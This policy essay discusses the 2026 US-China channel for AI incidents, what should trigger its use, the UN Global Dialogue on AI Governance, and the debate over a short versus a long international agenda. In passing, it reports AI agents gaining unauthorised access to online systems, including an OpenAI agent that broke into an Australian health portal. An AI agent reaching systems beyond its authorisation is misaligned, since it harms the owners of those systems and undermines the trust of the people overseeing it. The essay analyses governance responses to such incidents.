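On 25 September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", and the Chinese one to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the two sides may mean the same thing. But many researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, and under that definition the American wording would cover no incident so far. The two governments should agree on which incidents the channel covers before either has to decide whether to use it.

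The announcement of a US-China communication channel for AI incidents left out most of the details needed to make it work. It gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese health portal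 as OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's, Triolo's trigger would require a call, but Chan's probably would not because nobody was hurt.

Triolo's trigger would be more useful for preventing a crisis. A Chinese security team that finds an American agent in a government system can't easily tell an accident from an attack, and an early call could prevent retaliation. But a trigger this broad could produce too many calls. Suppose American developers discover ten unauthorised accesses a year that involve China. Officials could handle ten calls, but they might stop taking the calls seriously if AI agents became common enough to produce 1,000. The two governments could send minor cases in a weekly file and call only about those that might look like an attack.

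A government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo said that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's rules would not have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach, so the American officials responsible for calling Beijing might never learn of a similar breach in China. If OpenAI again took almost two months to notice, the channel would go unused when a warning mattered most.

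On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. Exchanging written practices is close to what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, so it should be safer than testing each other's models.

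Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship will allow. If he is right, it would be better to use the next talks to work out the details of the channel than to add subjects.

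### What the UN's dialogue produced

One of the channel's two members is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every government and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Donmez (2026) reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that the Dialogue attracted representatives from 170 countries, more than 4,000 participants and over 1,500 written submissions.

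In the submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The press release does not separate rich governments from poor ones, so it can't show that poorer countries care less about safety. The two priorities also overlap, since a government that can't test a chatbot has little way of knowing whether it is safe.

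The results were mostly appeals and plans for further work. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) lists calls for flexible rules, international technical cooperation, protection of human rights, and a move from abstract ethics to practical measures. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, and the General Assembly will consider a fund to narrow the gap in access to AI. Contributors asked in more than 500 submissions for the process to continue, and a second session will take place in New York in May 2027.

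Critics doubt that the UN can get much further. Chatham House, a British research institute, finds that neither the UN nor bodies such as the OECD and the G20 have made substantial progress on global AI governance, and that most international institutions can't enforce rules on states and companies. In Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026), Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, calls agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible". But the Dialogue was meant for discussion, and it gave governments with no authority over any frontier developer a place to say what they need.

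### A short agenda or a long one?

One position is that states should begin with a few catastrophic risks on which rivals agree. GCSP argues that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance began with narrow, practical measures, and that states seldom start by negotiating a comprehensive system. A short agenda is also easier to finish. If negotiators have six topics, each with an independent 70% chance of agreement, they have a 12% chance of agreeing on all six as a single package, but can expect about four agreements if they negotiate each topic separately.

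The other position is that an agenda chosen by the most powerful states will leave out harms that poorer countries already experience. GCSP proposes that international rules should cover only models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and only the four most serious risks. That would exclude most voice-cloning programs, regardless of how many people they are used to defraud. It would also exclude the low-paid work of labelling violent images and most socioeconomic harms, which South African newspapers cover more than any other kind.

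Companies' own safety policies have similar gaps. Bengio and colleagues summarise the frameworks of 12 AI developers. Nearly all cover biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or both, but only two, NVIDIA's and Cohere's, name discrimination, and none names job loss. A short international agenda would therefore concentrate on risks that developers already say they are managing. Governments would still have reason to include those risks, because few outsiders have checked whether the companies keep their promises. But the omitted harms may get no attention from either governments or developers.

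A pandemic or an attack on the banking system would hurt poorer countries at least as badly as richer ones, as supporters of a short agenda can point out. But poorer countries would have to take the evidence for these risks largely on trust, because the test results belong to foreign companies. They can document scams and lost jobs themselves, so an agenda that includes some of these harms gives them a reason to take part and something to contribute.

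A longer agenda also makes trades between countries possible, which the calculation above leaves out. A country with no frontier developers gains little from promising to report incidents with frontier models, but it might agree if richer countries trained its investigators in return. That training would serve both agendas, because the same investigators could trace an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computer systems and a scammer who cloned a voice.

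The dispute is easier to settle if negotiators accept that different topics need different members. The United States and China can set up a channel between themselves, and they should not wait for 191 other states to agree on its rules. Stopping voice-cloning scams requires cooperation among the countries where the callers, software companies, banks and victims are, and a regional group could start without the United States or China. Baerbock made a similar argument in Geneva when she urged governments to protect children now instead of waiting for a global framework.

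Starting with a short agenda is risky because it may stay short once officials and money are committed to it. It may also leave out third countries, even when they are the victims. If an American AI agent broke into the systems of a hospital in Nairobi, the September announcement would not require anyone to tell Kenya. The United States and China could promise to warn any country whose systems are affected, and other governments could ask them for that promise at the New York session in May.
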